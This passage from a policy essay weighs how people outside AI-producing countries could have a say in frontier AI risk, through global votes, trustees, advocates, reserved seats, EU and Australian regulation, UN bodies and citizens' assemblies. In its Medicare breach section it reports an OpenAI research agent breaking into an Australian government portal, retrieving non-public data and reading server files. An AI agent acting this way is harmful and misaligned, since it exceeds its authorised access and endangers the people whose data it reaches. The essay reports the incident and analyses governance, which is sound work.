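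Realists, who see international politics as a struggle for power among states, doubt that states would ever agree to create enough central power. In their view, a state gives up its independence only when another conquers it or when it needs allies against a common enemy, and the world as a whole has no outside enemy. Koenig-Archibugi answers with two examples of power shifting for other reasons. Only 23 of 121 cases of national independence between 1816 and 1980 involved fighting between local and imperial forces before or at independence, and he thinks the declining legitimacy of colonial rule was an important cause. European governments also gave real powers to the European Parliament, largely because they worried that their union wasn't democratic enough.

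These cases show that states sometimes give up power without losing a war, but not that a state would do so during a race it thought it was winning. The realists' own argument suggests that states might give up power when facing a common enemy, and an AI system outside human control might be the nearest thing to one that the world has ever had. That would help only if governments came to believe in the danger while they could still prevent it.

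Enforcement would be easier for a body that dealt only with frontier AI, because few countries have companies that can train the most capable models. But those countries include the United States and China, which would be the hardest to compel.

### Would voters know enough?

Dahl and Thomas Christiano both worry that global politics would be too complicated for voters, who already struggle to follow politics at home and would have even less reason to make the effort. Valentini replies that within countries, parties and professional politicians already do much of the work of following politics for voters. Organizations such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International do some of this across borders, and global parties might one day do more. The reply is weaker for frontier AI because specialists disagree widely about the danger and outsiders often can't see the test results.

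Dahl addressed a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He contrasted democracy with guardianship, the idea, which goes back to Plato, that people with superior knowledge should rule. He argued that decisions about nuclear weapons need moral judgment as well as technical knowledge, and that technical experts have no special claim to moral judgment. In the same way, an AI researcher may know far better than a farmer how likely a model is to escape from a test, but she doesn't therefore know how many lives it would be right to risk for a cure.

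Even if experts only estimate the risk and the public decides how much to accept, the choice of which experts to believe may settle the decision when their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Experts also choose which dangers to study. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), argue that the most influential approach to studying human extinction relies on moral views that don't represent those of most people. They want a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations.

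A critic can answer that an unusual moral view may be correct, and that the public may be complacent about a kind of disaster nobody has seen. Many voters would also find it hard to say why they preferred a risk limit of one in a million to one in ten thousand. These difficulties are real, but they are a poor reason to leave the decision to AI companies, because company staff are also unrepresentative and many of them stand to gain from a release. The difficulties better support giving voters time and help to learn about the issue, or asking a smaller group chosen by lot to do so.

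### Deciding in time

Companies release models much faster than anyone could organize worldwide votes on them. India has more experience with very large elections than any other country, and it spreads the voting alone over several weeks, so the 30-day window for federal testing would leave little time for a worldwide vote. If a model escaped during a test, people might have only hours to respond.

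American voters did not vote on their government's June order to Anthropic either. Democracies usually handle urgent decisions by letting officials act under existing rules and judging them afterwards. A global constituency could likewise vote on a limit every few years and appoint staff to apply it. The need for speed is therefore a strong objection to either electorate voting on each release, but a much weaker objection to voting on the rules.

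The rules might go out of date between votes. A limit on the computing power used in training, for example, could miss dangerous models if companies learned to build them with less. A limit on the chance of extinction would last longer, but the staff would have to estimate that chance for each new model, which would give them much of the power that voters were trying to control.

Building a global body would also take far longer than holding a vote. The European Parliament began in 1952 as an assembly with little power, and Europeans didn't elect its members directly until 1979, even though their countries were neighbouring democracies with no deadline. Valentini can treat global democracy as a distant ideal because trade and climate policy will still need governing in fifty years. But if superintelligence arrives within a year, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks it might, or even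 within ten years, a global vote could be infeasible for the whole time the woman in Nairobi needs it.

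## Representing foreign publics inside national institutions

Because a worldwide electorate would take decades to build and Congress could vote on an AI bill as soon as next month, some theorists ask how existing national institutions could take account of people abroad. Legislators could act as trustees for them, an appointed advocate could speak for them, or the legislature could reserve seats for them.

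Suppose the House of Representatives is debating a bill that forbids companies to release any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. A member offers an amendment that would let the president raise the limit to one in ten thousand whenever he thinks American companies are losing their lead. The expected deaths from a release at the higher limit would be about 34,000 in the United States and 786,000 elsewhere. The amendment passes by 222 votes to 213 in a chamber whose members are accountable only to Americans.

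### Legislators as trustees

In trustee representation, people act for others who didn't choose them and can't remove them. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti thinks governments are already trustees for foreigners in this sense. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti, 2013), he compares the older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off by rivers or deserts, and says a state today is more like the owner of a small apartment in a crowded high-rise, where about two hundred families live and have nowhere else to go.

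Benvenisti gives three grounds for this view in his summary of the article for an online *AJIL Symposium* (Benvenisti, 2013). First, if each people governs itself with no regard for the others, they can all lose control over their own lives. Second, governments must recognize that everyone has equal moral worth, so they need a reason for treating foreigners differently. Third, since the earth belongs to everyone, a state owes outsiders some explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

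He derives several duties from these grounds. A state must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy and give the people it affects a voice in the process. It must accommodate them when doing so doesn't set back its own interests, and in catastrophes it may have to accept some loss. It may still favour its own citizens. These duties apply to legislatures, governments and courts, and they hold even if other states don't reciprocate, though a state may take that into account.

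If the House adopted these duties, American voters would still choose its members, who would keep all their present powers. But before the vote, a committee would have to invite comments from abroad, publish the figures of 786,000 and 34,000 side by side, and explain why it supported the amendment anyway. If Kenya asked for a clause requiring the president to tell foreign health ministries each time he raised the limit, Congress should agree, because the clause would hardly burden the United States.

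America might lose its lead if it dropped the amendment altogether, so it would have a duty to drop it only under the exception for catastrophes. If that exception covers extinction at all, it has to apply beforehand, because a state can't bear any burden after extinction. This is a reply to supporters of the amendment who might say that a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe isn't a catastrophe.

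People abroad could not punish a member of Congress who ignored their interests. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two views of who may hold powerful people to account: those affected by their actions, or those who entrusted them with power. Ohio voters can take back the power they gave their member, but a woman in Nairobi can only hope that the member or those voters will care about a foreigner's reasons. Benvenisti suggests that national or international courts might monitor trustees, but an American court is unlikely to tell members of Congress how to weigh foreign lives when they vote.

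International law may be moving slowly in Benvenisti's direction. In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in an opinion on states' duties regarding climate change. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) thinks the opinion supports his theory in several respects, including its demand that states consider others. But the court used the phrase in discussing future generations, and the opinion is advisory, so it would put little pressure on the House.

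### Trusteeship and empire

Colonial powers also called themselves trustees, and the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice points out in *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire* (2015) that states have used this language to justify expansion for hundreds of years. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel argued that Europeans could lawfully settle land for which its inhabitants had "no particular need". The powers that formalized the division of Africa at Berlin in 1885 claimed to care about the moral and material well-being of Africans, and the League of Nations later justified a new form of colonial rule as trusteeship. Benvenisti, who uses Vattel as a source, concedes much of this history in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015).

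Trusteeship has gone badly within countries too. In the 1920s the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ŝa spent five weeks investigating the Oklahoma courts that oversaw Native people's property. She and her co-authors found "legalized plunder" of land and wealth, as Davis recounts in *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*. Trust law, which is supposed to make one person look after another's interests, was central to the plunder.

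Benvenisti replies that his version limits powerful states, because it gives foreigners a say in a state's decisions without giving that state authority in their countries. He also thinks the word's history is a reason to keep it, since a gentler term such as "stewardship" would make people less suspicious. He writes that "we should not trust our trustees," and that they must therefore prove they are serving us.

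This reply works well for a bill that restrains American companies, but a state could easily move from the limiting version to the licensing one. In a chapter of Sela and Amir's *Extraterritorialities in Occupied Worlds*, the legal scholar Cedric Ryngaert partly defends states that apply their own laws abroad for the sake of humanity. One of his examples is the European Union applying its climate rules to foreign airlines that use its airports. He thinks powerful states can act as "benevolent hegemons" when international institutions fail, since doing nothing may be worse. But he warns that they may put disproportionate burdens on foreigners while claiming to defend everyone.

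Congress might pass a law, in humanity's name, that forbids foreign companies to build the most dangerous AI models and lets the president exempt American companies. People in Kenya would be somewhat safer, but the United States would hold even more of the power over their lives. It would also have decided, as humanity's trustee, that its own companies were safe and foreign ones were not.

### An advocate for people abroad

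Legislators have many other concerns, so Congress could give someone else the job of speaking for foreigners. In *Democratic theory and global society* (1999), the usual reference for this idea, Dennis Thompson suggests a public advocate or forum that would put foreigners' case to the legislature. Congress could, for example, appoint an advocate for a single six-year term, with the right to read confidential test results, speak in committee, and delay a vote for 30 days.

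Several countries have tried something similar for future generations, who also can't speak for themselves in a legislature. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could demand information from public bodies and give his opinion on bills. He could also ask for time to prepare that opinion, which gave him some power to delay them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint a successor, and it later abolished the post. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner in 2008 who could investigate complaints about the environment and take polluters to court. Less than four years later, a reform merged the office into the general ombudsman's, leaving a deputy with weaker powers.

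The Welsh commissioner, created by a 2015 act, has lasted longer. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who can review how public bodies plan for the long term and recommend changes. Those bodies must respond but can decline to follow a recommendation if they have a good reason. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport, and in 2019 the government cancelled it. The road was also expensive and had other opponents, so it is hard to tell how much difference she made.

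None of these commissioners had a vote or a veto. The two with more power to obstruct lost their offices or much of their independence within about a decade, while the one who mostly advises has survived. Three cases can't establish a rule, but this is roughly what we should expect when the people an office obstructs can also abolish it.

In the imagined vote, an advocate would have to persuade members. If she changed five members' minds, the amendment would fail by 218 votes to 217. She might do it by using the test results to show that a model whose risk the company put at one in a million was closer to one in a thousand. Even if she didn't affect the vote, she could give foreign governments and journalists 30 days to react.

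An advocate for foreign publics would have one advantage over a commissioner for future generations. Tännsjö objected that the unborn could never hold their representatives responsible, but people in Nairobi can read what an advocate says about them and complain if she gets it wrong. Congress could require her to consult people abroad and publish their criticisms, although it would still have the final say over her job.

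A well-meaning advocate may not know what foreigners want. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013) studied private schemes for improving labour standards in poor countries. Most relied on what they call proxy accountability, in which consumers and activists hold managers to account on the workers' behalf. In some cases, the workers didn't seem to welcome the results. An American advocate who spent her days with researchers worried about extinction could easily misjudge what foreigners want in the same way. She might fight the amendment when many Kenyans would accept a higher risk to get a malaria drug sooner.

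### Sanctions on someone else's behalf

The advocate also cannot punish anyone. On the standard view, holding someone to account includes imposing a sanction if they fail in their duties without a good excuse. Jennifer Rubenstein points out in *Accountability in an unequal world* that weak people usually can't hold strong ones to account in this way. Since inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, she looks for a second-best arrangement, surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts for the weak. *Guarding the guards* (Hirschmann, 2018) describes a related arrangement in which third parties hold international organizations to account for human rights violations, because the traditional methods have often failed.

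For the AI bill, a surrogate could be a court, a campaign group, or another government. The European Union, for example, has much more leverage over American companies than Kenya does. If a company released a model that only the higher limit allows, the EU could bar the model from the European market, partly for the sake of people in Kenya. A company that expects this has a reason to stay below the lower limit even though Congress has allowed the higher one.

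But Europeans would choose when to use it. They might punish a release that worried them and overlook one that mainly endangered Kenyans, or drop the matter in exchange for a trade deal. Kenyans would then depend on two foreign powers instead of one. If the two disagreed often enough, Kenyans would be safer, though republicans would still say that Kenyans controlled neither.

### Seats without votes

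A reserved seat would give people abroad a representative whom they chose and could replace. Legislatures in the United States already have members who represent people outside the ordinary electorate, though none of those people are foreigners in the usual sense. In Maine, the Penobscot Nation and the Passamaquoddy Tribe have sent representatives to the state's House since the first half of the nineteenth century, long before the state let people on reservations vote in its elections. The tribes choose these representatives, who can speak and sponsor bills but can't vote on the floor.

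Maine's tribal representatives have put many tribal issues before the House, but the state has often ignored them. In May 2015 the Penobscot and Passamaquoddy representatives walked out in protest at the state's treatment of the tribes. The House could pass bills just as easily without them, so the walkout put little pressure on it beyond publicity.

The District of Columbia and five island territories each elect a member of the U.S. House who can't vote for the Speaker or on the final passage of bills. These members can introduce bills, speak in debates, and vote in committees. In 2016 Congress put Puerto Rico's public finances under an oversight board, and Puerto Rico's only elected member couldn't vote on the bill's final passage.

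Some Congresses have also let these delegates vote when the whole House sits as a committee to consider amendments. Democratic majorities allowed it in 1993, 2007 and 2019. Republican majorities ended it in 1995 and 2011, but the Republican majority that took over in 2023 kept it. Under the rule, if the delegates' votes decided the result, the House had to vote again without them.

Suppose people abroad had ten delegates under that rule, all opposed to raising the risk limit. The amendment would first fail by 223 votes to 222. Because the delegates had decided the result, the House would vote again without them, and the amendment would pass by 222 to 213, as before, so the delegates could never change the final result.

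Delegates for foreign publics could still have useful influence before the final vote, though the count wouldn't show it. In committee, they could question the company's witnesses and propose a narrower waiver, perhaps one lasting only 90 days. Members who wanted to support the company without seeming reckless might welcome it.

### Seats with votes

If the ten foreign members had full votes, the amendment would fail by 223 to 222, and the defeat would stand. Ten seats would be only about 2% of the enlarged House, which is enough to matter when the American members are closely divided but not against a large American majority. Each foreign seat would represent 786 million people, compared with 780,000 for each American seat, so an American would have about a thousand times as much representation as a foreigner. Giving everyone the same representation would take around 10,000 foreign seats.

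Schmitter proposes that parliaments exchange seats, so that each country gives up a little control at home and gains a little influence abroad. This is more attractive than giving seats away for nothing, especially between countries that affect each other about equally. But it gets unwieldy with many partners. If all 193 members of the United Nations exchanged two seats with one another, every parliament would have 384 foreign members, nearly as many as the US House of Representatives has American members. Congress might also see little reason to trade seats with Kenya, whose decisions put few Americans at risk.

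Joachim Blatter and Johannes Schulz argued in 2022 for overlapping national democracies, in which peoples keep their own parliaments but take some part in one another's. This fits well with Koenig-Archibugi's 2012 idea of "fuzzy citizenship", which treats belonging to a state as a matter of degree. A person could be fully a citizen of Kenya and very slightly a citizen of the United States, which seems a fair description of someone whom American law can endanger but can't tax or arrest. Fuzzy citizenship also suggests why ten seats might be about right and 10,000 would be far too many, though it doesn't determine the exact number.

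Foreign members would have a weaker claim to vote on American schools than on extinction risk, so a sensible scheme would limit them to certain bills. But Congress often packs unrelated measures into one large bill. If its leaders put the AI waiver into the annual defence bill, the foreign members would either get a vote on the whole bill or lose their vote on the waiver. Letting them vote on the waiver as a separate amendment would solve this, but only if the leaders allowed it.

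### Would Congress ever agree?

Giving foreign representatives votes in the US House would require a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution requires members to be American citizens chosen by the people of the states. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states, which isn't going to happen soon. Non-voting delegates hold their seats under ordinary statutes, which Congress can repeal. A federal appeals court has described these delegates as "would-be congressmen", and it is doubtful that a delegate from Kenya would fit even that description.

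Political incentives are a bigger obstacle than the law. A member of Congress who gave foreigners a voice would make her job harder and win no votes. Congress has been slow to add a representative even when it had promised one. An 1835 treaty entitled the Cherokee Nation to a House delegate once Congress provided for one. The Nation named a delegate in 2019, and a House committee held a hearing in 2022, but the House didn't seat her.

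A duty to hear foreigners would be much easier to adopt, because the House can write one into its own rules by a simple majority, though a later majority could remove it just as easily. European AI law already binds American companies, so they would gain from an American say in European lawmaking and might support a European say in American lawmaking in return. Their support might give Congress a better reason to act. But an exchange between rich allies would do nothing for the woman in Nairobi, who has the least influence.

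### Who would speak for people in China?

China would expect some of the ten seats because of its large population. If its government chose the members, they would speak for the government. This might not matter for the amendment, because a Chinese official and a Chinese farmer could both want American companies to accept a low risk limit, for different reasons. It would matter if the House were voting on a bill that offered to lower the American limit further in return for inspections of Chinese laboratories. The farmer might well be safer under that bill, but the official would probably oppose it.

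Leaving out every country without free elections would deny a say to people who already have no vote at home. An advocate avoids the problem of choosing members, because the US Congress would appoint her rather than the Chinese government. But people in China could reasonably doubt that someone chosen by their government's main rival would speak for them. She could consult Chinese people abroad and independent researchers, but she would have to guess what most people in China thought.

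### Tokenism and foreign interference

The weakest versions of these designs could leave people abroad worse off. A committee that had heard one Kenyan witness could claim to have consulted the world, and a company could repeat the claim in its advertising. To be more than a token, a representative probably needs some power to compel others to act. An advocate who can obtain the test results or delay the vote has some power even if she loses, whereas the House could ignore a delegate who can only speak.

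The more power the position carries, though, the more it will worry people who fear foreign interference. American law bars foreigners who aren't permanent residents from spending money on American elections. A federal court upheld that ban, and the Supreme Court affirmed without comment. Many Americans would find it absurd to give a vote in Congress to a foreigner who can't legally pay for a campaign leaflet.

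Foreign governments and large foreign companies already hire lobbyists in Washington, while a tea grower in Kenya can't. A public advocate would differ from a secret campaign to swing an election because it would speak openly and help people who have no money to spend on influence.

This doesn't deal with secrets. Test results may describe how to make a model attack a power grid, and a delegate chosen by a foreign government might pass them on. Congress could restrict the results to an American advocate with a security clearance. She would know enough to challenge the company's estimate, but the people she represents would have to trust her, because she couldn't tell them what she had read.

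## Influence through one's own government

People abroad would not need an advocate in Congress if someone already spoke for them, and the conventional view is that their own governments do. Every government can regulate what companies sell on its territory, bargain with other governments, and vote in international bodies. Sam Altman made a similar point to the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he said that labs in San Francisco couldn't make the most important decisions alone, and that "governments accountable to the people they serve" must help shape them.

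On this view, the woman in Nairobi influences AI policy the way she influences Kenya's trade treaties, by helping to elect the politicians who negotiate them. The advantages of this arrangement are that it needs no worldwide electorate, leaves American elections to Americans, and fits the argument that each people has a claim to a fair part in setting the limit on risk. But it works only if she has some influence over her government, and her government has some influence over the companies that could kill her or the states that let them operate.

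### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act, which binds foreign companies that sell their models in Europe, puts its strictest duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this group. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce the serious risks it poses, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, make a company restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

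A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion. That might not deter a company that expected to build superintelligence first, but losing a market of about 450 million mostly prosperous people would hurt it more. If Kenya passed an identical law, a company that disliked it could stop selling there, and Kenyans would lose the product while still facing the risk.

The EU AI Act regulates training only indirectly, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe still has to prepare to comply with the Act while training it, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computing threshold. But a company can keep a model for internal use. As long as OpenAI doesn't offer GPT-6.1 Astra in Europe, the Commission probably has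 little power over what the company's staff do with it.

Even for models on sale, the Act addresses risks "at Union level". Human extinction would qualify, so Kenyans get some protection against extinction because Europeans want that protection for themselves. An epidemic might get less attention if European hospitals could contain it but Kenyan hospitals couldn't. An ordinary European has only a tiny share in choosing the EU's lawmakers, but a Kenyan has none.

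### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident in Australia showed how little a government may know about a foreign company's tests. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It retrieved non-public data from the Medicare portal, read parts of the server's internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

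Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts the delay in reporting the breach, based on documents that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. On September 10, twelve weeks after the breach happened, the company emailed an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The government was therefore responsible for part of the delay, though a much smaller part than the company.

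On October 6 a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon conceded that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told the people affected much sooner. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

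The woman in Nairobi could follow all this through Kenya's public broadcaster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact technical people. He said OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic said it had searched its own records and found no such breaches in Australia. Both companies told the committee they would welcome a law requiring them to report incidents. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that they acknowledged reporting was, for now, at their own discretion.

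On November 10, the government announced that it accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and would set up an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, under legislation planned for 2027. Companies would have to allow independent checks of their models and quickly report incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence, for companies whose models do harm that reasonable steps could have prevented. It remains unclear whether the June breach violated any Australian law.

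Representative government worked fairly well for Australian voters after the breach. Their elected representatives questioned a senior executive in public, and their prime minister complained directly to Altman. In an August survey, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity, so a politician who took the breach seriously was also reflecting public opinion. But parliament could investigate only because the company had reported itself, and the government hasn't published the full review. The prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons.

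The planned law would cover more than sales. Its standards would address security at every stage of a model's development and apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A government can thus use access to its market to influence how a company trains its models, if the company wants that access and inspectors can find out what it does in California. A "failure to prevent" offence might also cover a company that sells nothing in Australia, because the offence would punish the harm, but Australian prosecutors would still have to get hold of the company's managers or its money.

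Australia also has things that AI companies want, including sites for data centres and a large body of copyrighted work. Its security agencies want frontier companies to train models in Australia so that the government gains "access and influence". This would give the government more direct control than a sales ban, because Australian police can enter a data centre in Sydney. However, the companies say they need changes to copyright law before they invest, and the government has refused them an exemption. A company could also put its data centre in a country that asked for less. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but a health ministry in a small, poor country probably couldn't expect the same in-person apology.

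### One country, one seat

Kenya and the United States have the same formal standing at the United Nations. Finlay (2026) points out in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that all 193 member states passed the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel has 40 researchers from different disciplines and regions, and it published its first assessment on July 1. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that the panel concluded in September that the Hugging Face breach gave no assurance that people could reliably control such systems.

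This could help a government that has no AI experts, because it can quote the panel when a company claims its models are safe. But the panel only studies evidence and gives advice. It can't order a company to hand over test results or stop a training run. Its members serve as scientists, not national delegates, so a Kenyan researcher on the panel wouldn't speak for Kenya.

Governments also speak for their countries in a second UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It held its first session over two days in Geneva in July, after months of consultations on several continents. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary on September 8. The next session will take place in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on the main priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal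 Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they will all accept.

Giving countries equal seats gives people very unequal weight. The table uses rounded population figures and a world population of 8.2 billion. A weight of 1 is what each person would have if countries held votes in proportion to their populations.

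| Country | Population | Share of the world's people | Share of UN seats | Weight of one resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.5% | about 4,200 |
| Kenya | 57 million | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.75 |
| United States | 340 million | 4.1% | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 17.8% | 0.5% | 0.03 |

Kenyans do rather well under this system, because Kenya is only a little larger than the average member state. Indians do badly, because India and China together have more than a third of the world's people but about 1% of the seats. The 97 smallest countries, with less than 5% of the world's people, could outvote the other 96. Equal seats make sense as protection for small countries, which larger ones could otherwise ignore, but less sense as a measure of what people have at stake in extinction, since a Tuvaluan and an Indian both stand to lose their lives. Christiano's account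 of fair negotiation would allow states' bargaining power to be either equal or proportional to population, so it wouldn't settle the choice.

How the UN weights the seats matters little for now, because the Dialogue's conclusions are not binding. If seats were weighted by population, India would have 34 times the influence it has today over the final document, but a company in California could still ignore it. Companies could also train and release several new models in the ten months between the two sessions. Campaigners want the UN to add a separate track for ordinary citizens, but this would have the same weakness unless someone were required to act on the citizens' decisions.

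### Talks among the powerful

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, but it has only 15 members, and the United States and China are among the five that can veto its resolutions. Kenya wasn't a member when the Council met on September 23 to hear from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and international reporting of serious incidents. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that France called for an international framework, while the United States opposed a global regulator. Delangue said the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, including the gap between powerful states and everyone else.

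People from countries with little influence made a similar complaint. At the same session, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries couldn't just use technology designed elsewhere or receive rules they had hardly helped to write. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the UN's annual debate in 2026, up from only five countries four years earlier. Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said developing countries should have an equal voice. These speeches show that governments are using the channel the conventional answer recommends, but not that anyone with power over the companies has to listen.

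The smallest group may have the most power over the danger. In late September the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up the hotline for serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

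An agreement between these two governments could do more for the woman in Nairobi than UN summaries could, because most leading developers are in their countries. But it would leave out the roughly 6.4 billion people who live elsewhere. People in Nairobi would learn of a warning sent over the hotline only if Washington or Beijing passed it on, and Australia's experience suggests that this can take a while.

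The two governments could also agree on too much risk. In the earlier example, a model was worth a year of life to each resident of the company's home country and a tenth of a year to everyone else. A resident with forty years left to live would benefit on average if the chance of extinction was below 2.5%, because at 2.5% she would lose a year on average. An outsider with the same forty years left would benefit only if it was below 0.25%. If the United States and China both stood to gain as much as the home country does, and each bargained only for its own people, they could agree on a limit ten times too high for everyone else.

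### Who has both a vote and a government with leverage?

A retired teacher in Munich can vote in free elections, and her government helps run a market that AI companies don't want to lose. A farmer in Henan lives under a government with direct power over some of the leading developers, but he can't vote it out. The woman in Nairobi can vote against her government, but it has hardly any power over the developers. The conventional answer therefore works for the teacher but not for the farmer or the woman in Nairobi.

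Few people are in the teacher's position. The United States and the European Union have about 790 million people. Adding Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia brings the total to roughly 1.1 billion, or 13% of the world's population. Including India, which has competitive elections and an enormous number of potential customers, would raise the share to about 31%. This count is generous, since it equates an Australian's influence over a laboratory in California with a Californian's.

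A small country can have leverage over AI development. The Netherlands has only about 18 million people, but a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs government licences to export them. A Dutch voter may therefore have more influence over how much computing power AI developers can buy than an Indian voter does. Most countries have no comparable export to restrict.

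Governments like Kenya's could gain leverage by acting together. If every African government refused to admit models that hadn't passed the same independent tests, a company that rejected the tests would lose a market of some 1.5 billion people instead of Kenya's 57 million. The EU's members already do something like this. But many of these people are too poor to spend much on AI, and any government could abandon the joint position and offer the company a separate deal. The refusal would also do little about a model that a company kept for its own use, because it would restrict only sales.

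A government with leverage may not use it to reduce the danger its people fear. Governments in poor countries have good reason to want more AI. The World Bank thinks AI could bring developing countries a century of development in a decade if they act quickly, while the International Monetary Fund estimates that it would add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. A Kenyan who believed the first estimate might accept much more risk than one who believed the second. Wagner spoke of economic imbalances at the Security Council, and she may well have been putting what most Congolese people care about ahead of what worries researchers in California.

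It is hard to tell from an election what voters want on any single issue. A Kenyan who wants strict limits on AI, a new road and lower food prices has one vote to express all three wishes. If the candidate who promises the road wins, his victory doesn't show what chance of extinction his voters would accept, and he may never have asked them.

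## Global citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

One way to learn how much danger Kenyans would accept is to ask some of them, after giving them time to study the question. A citizens' assembly does this with a group chosen by lot to mirror a population. Its members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. According to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion.

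A deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin in 1988, also gives a random sample of people balanced briefing and time for small-group discussion. Participants answer the same questions privately before and after, without having to agree on anything, and the organisers publish how the answers changed. An assembly might recommend that nobody release a model with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and explain why. A poll might find that support for that limit rose from 40% to 60%. A government can adopt the assembly's recommendation, while the poll shows how many people still disagree, which can get lost when members are working towards a joint text. A poll can also include thousands of people, too many to draft a document together easily.

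### Drawing a sample of the world

There is no list of all the world's adults to draw names from, so the organisers of the Global Assembly on Food and Climate, which met online in early 2026, chose places first. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* explains that the organisers used an algorithm to pick points on a world map, with populous regions more likely to be chosen. Local organisations looked for possible participants around each point, and the organisers selected 105 of these people to get a suitable mix of ages, genders and levels of education.

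Recruitment is probably the weakest step. Even if the location is chosen at random, a local organisation will find it easiest to approach people who already trust it, and people with no spare time or no interest in public affairs will tend to refuse. Balancing the group by age and education doesn't correct for this. In China, organisers might be unable to recruit anyone without official approval.

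The organisers also slightly over-represented regions that climate change threatens. This is a mild version of Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea that people with more at stake should have more power. An assembly on extinction risk would have little reason to do the same, since every region faces the same danger. An assembly on engineered diseases might reasonably include more people from countries with weak hospitals.

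According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, each member had a local host who helped with translation and practical problems. The organisers paid the members and provided facilitators and note-takers. Over 14 three-hour sessions, members compared their own experience with expert evidence, considered possible futures, and worked out who would gain or lose from each proposal before drafting recommendations.

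Participants mostly worked in groups arranged by time zone, and the organisers passed ideas between the groups. This is sensible, but in an assembly on AI it would separate some of the people who most need to talk to each other. Nairobi is ten or eleven hours ahead of San Francisco, so a Kenyan participant would mostly learn what Californians thought through the organisers. She might also need an interpreter to convey the difference between a dangerous model and a merely unreliable one.

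### What a hundred seats can show

In a 100-seat assembly divided by population, India and China would together have about 35 seats and the United States about four. The table also gives the chance that a purely random draw of 100 people would include nobody from any given country.

| Country | Expected seats out of 100 | Expected seats out of 1,000 | Chance of no seat out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
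| India | 18 | 178 | almost zero |
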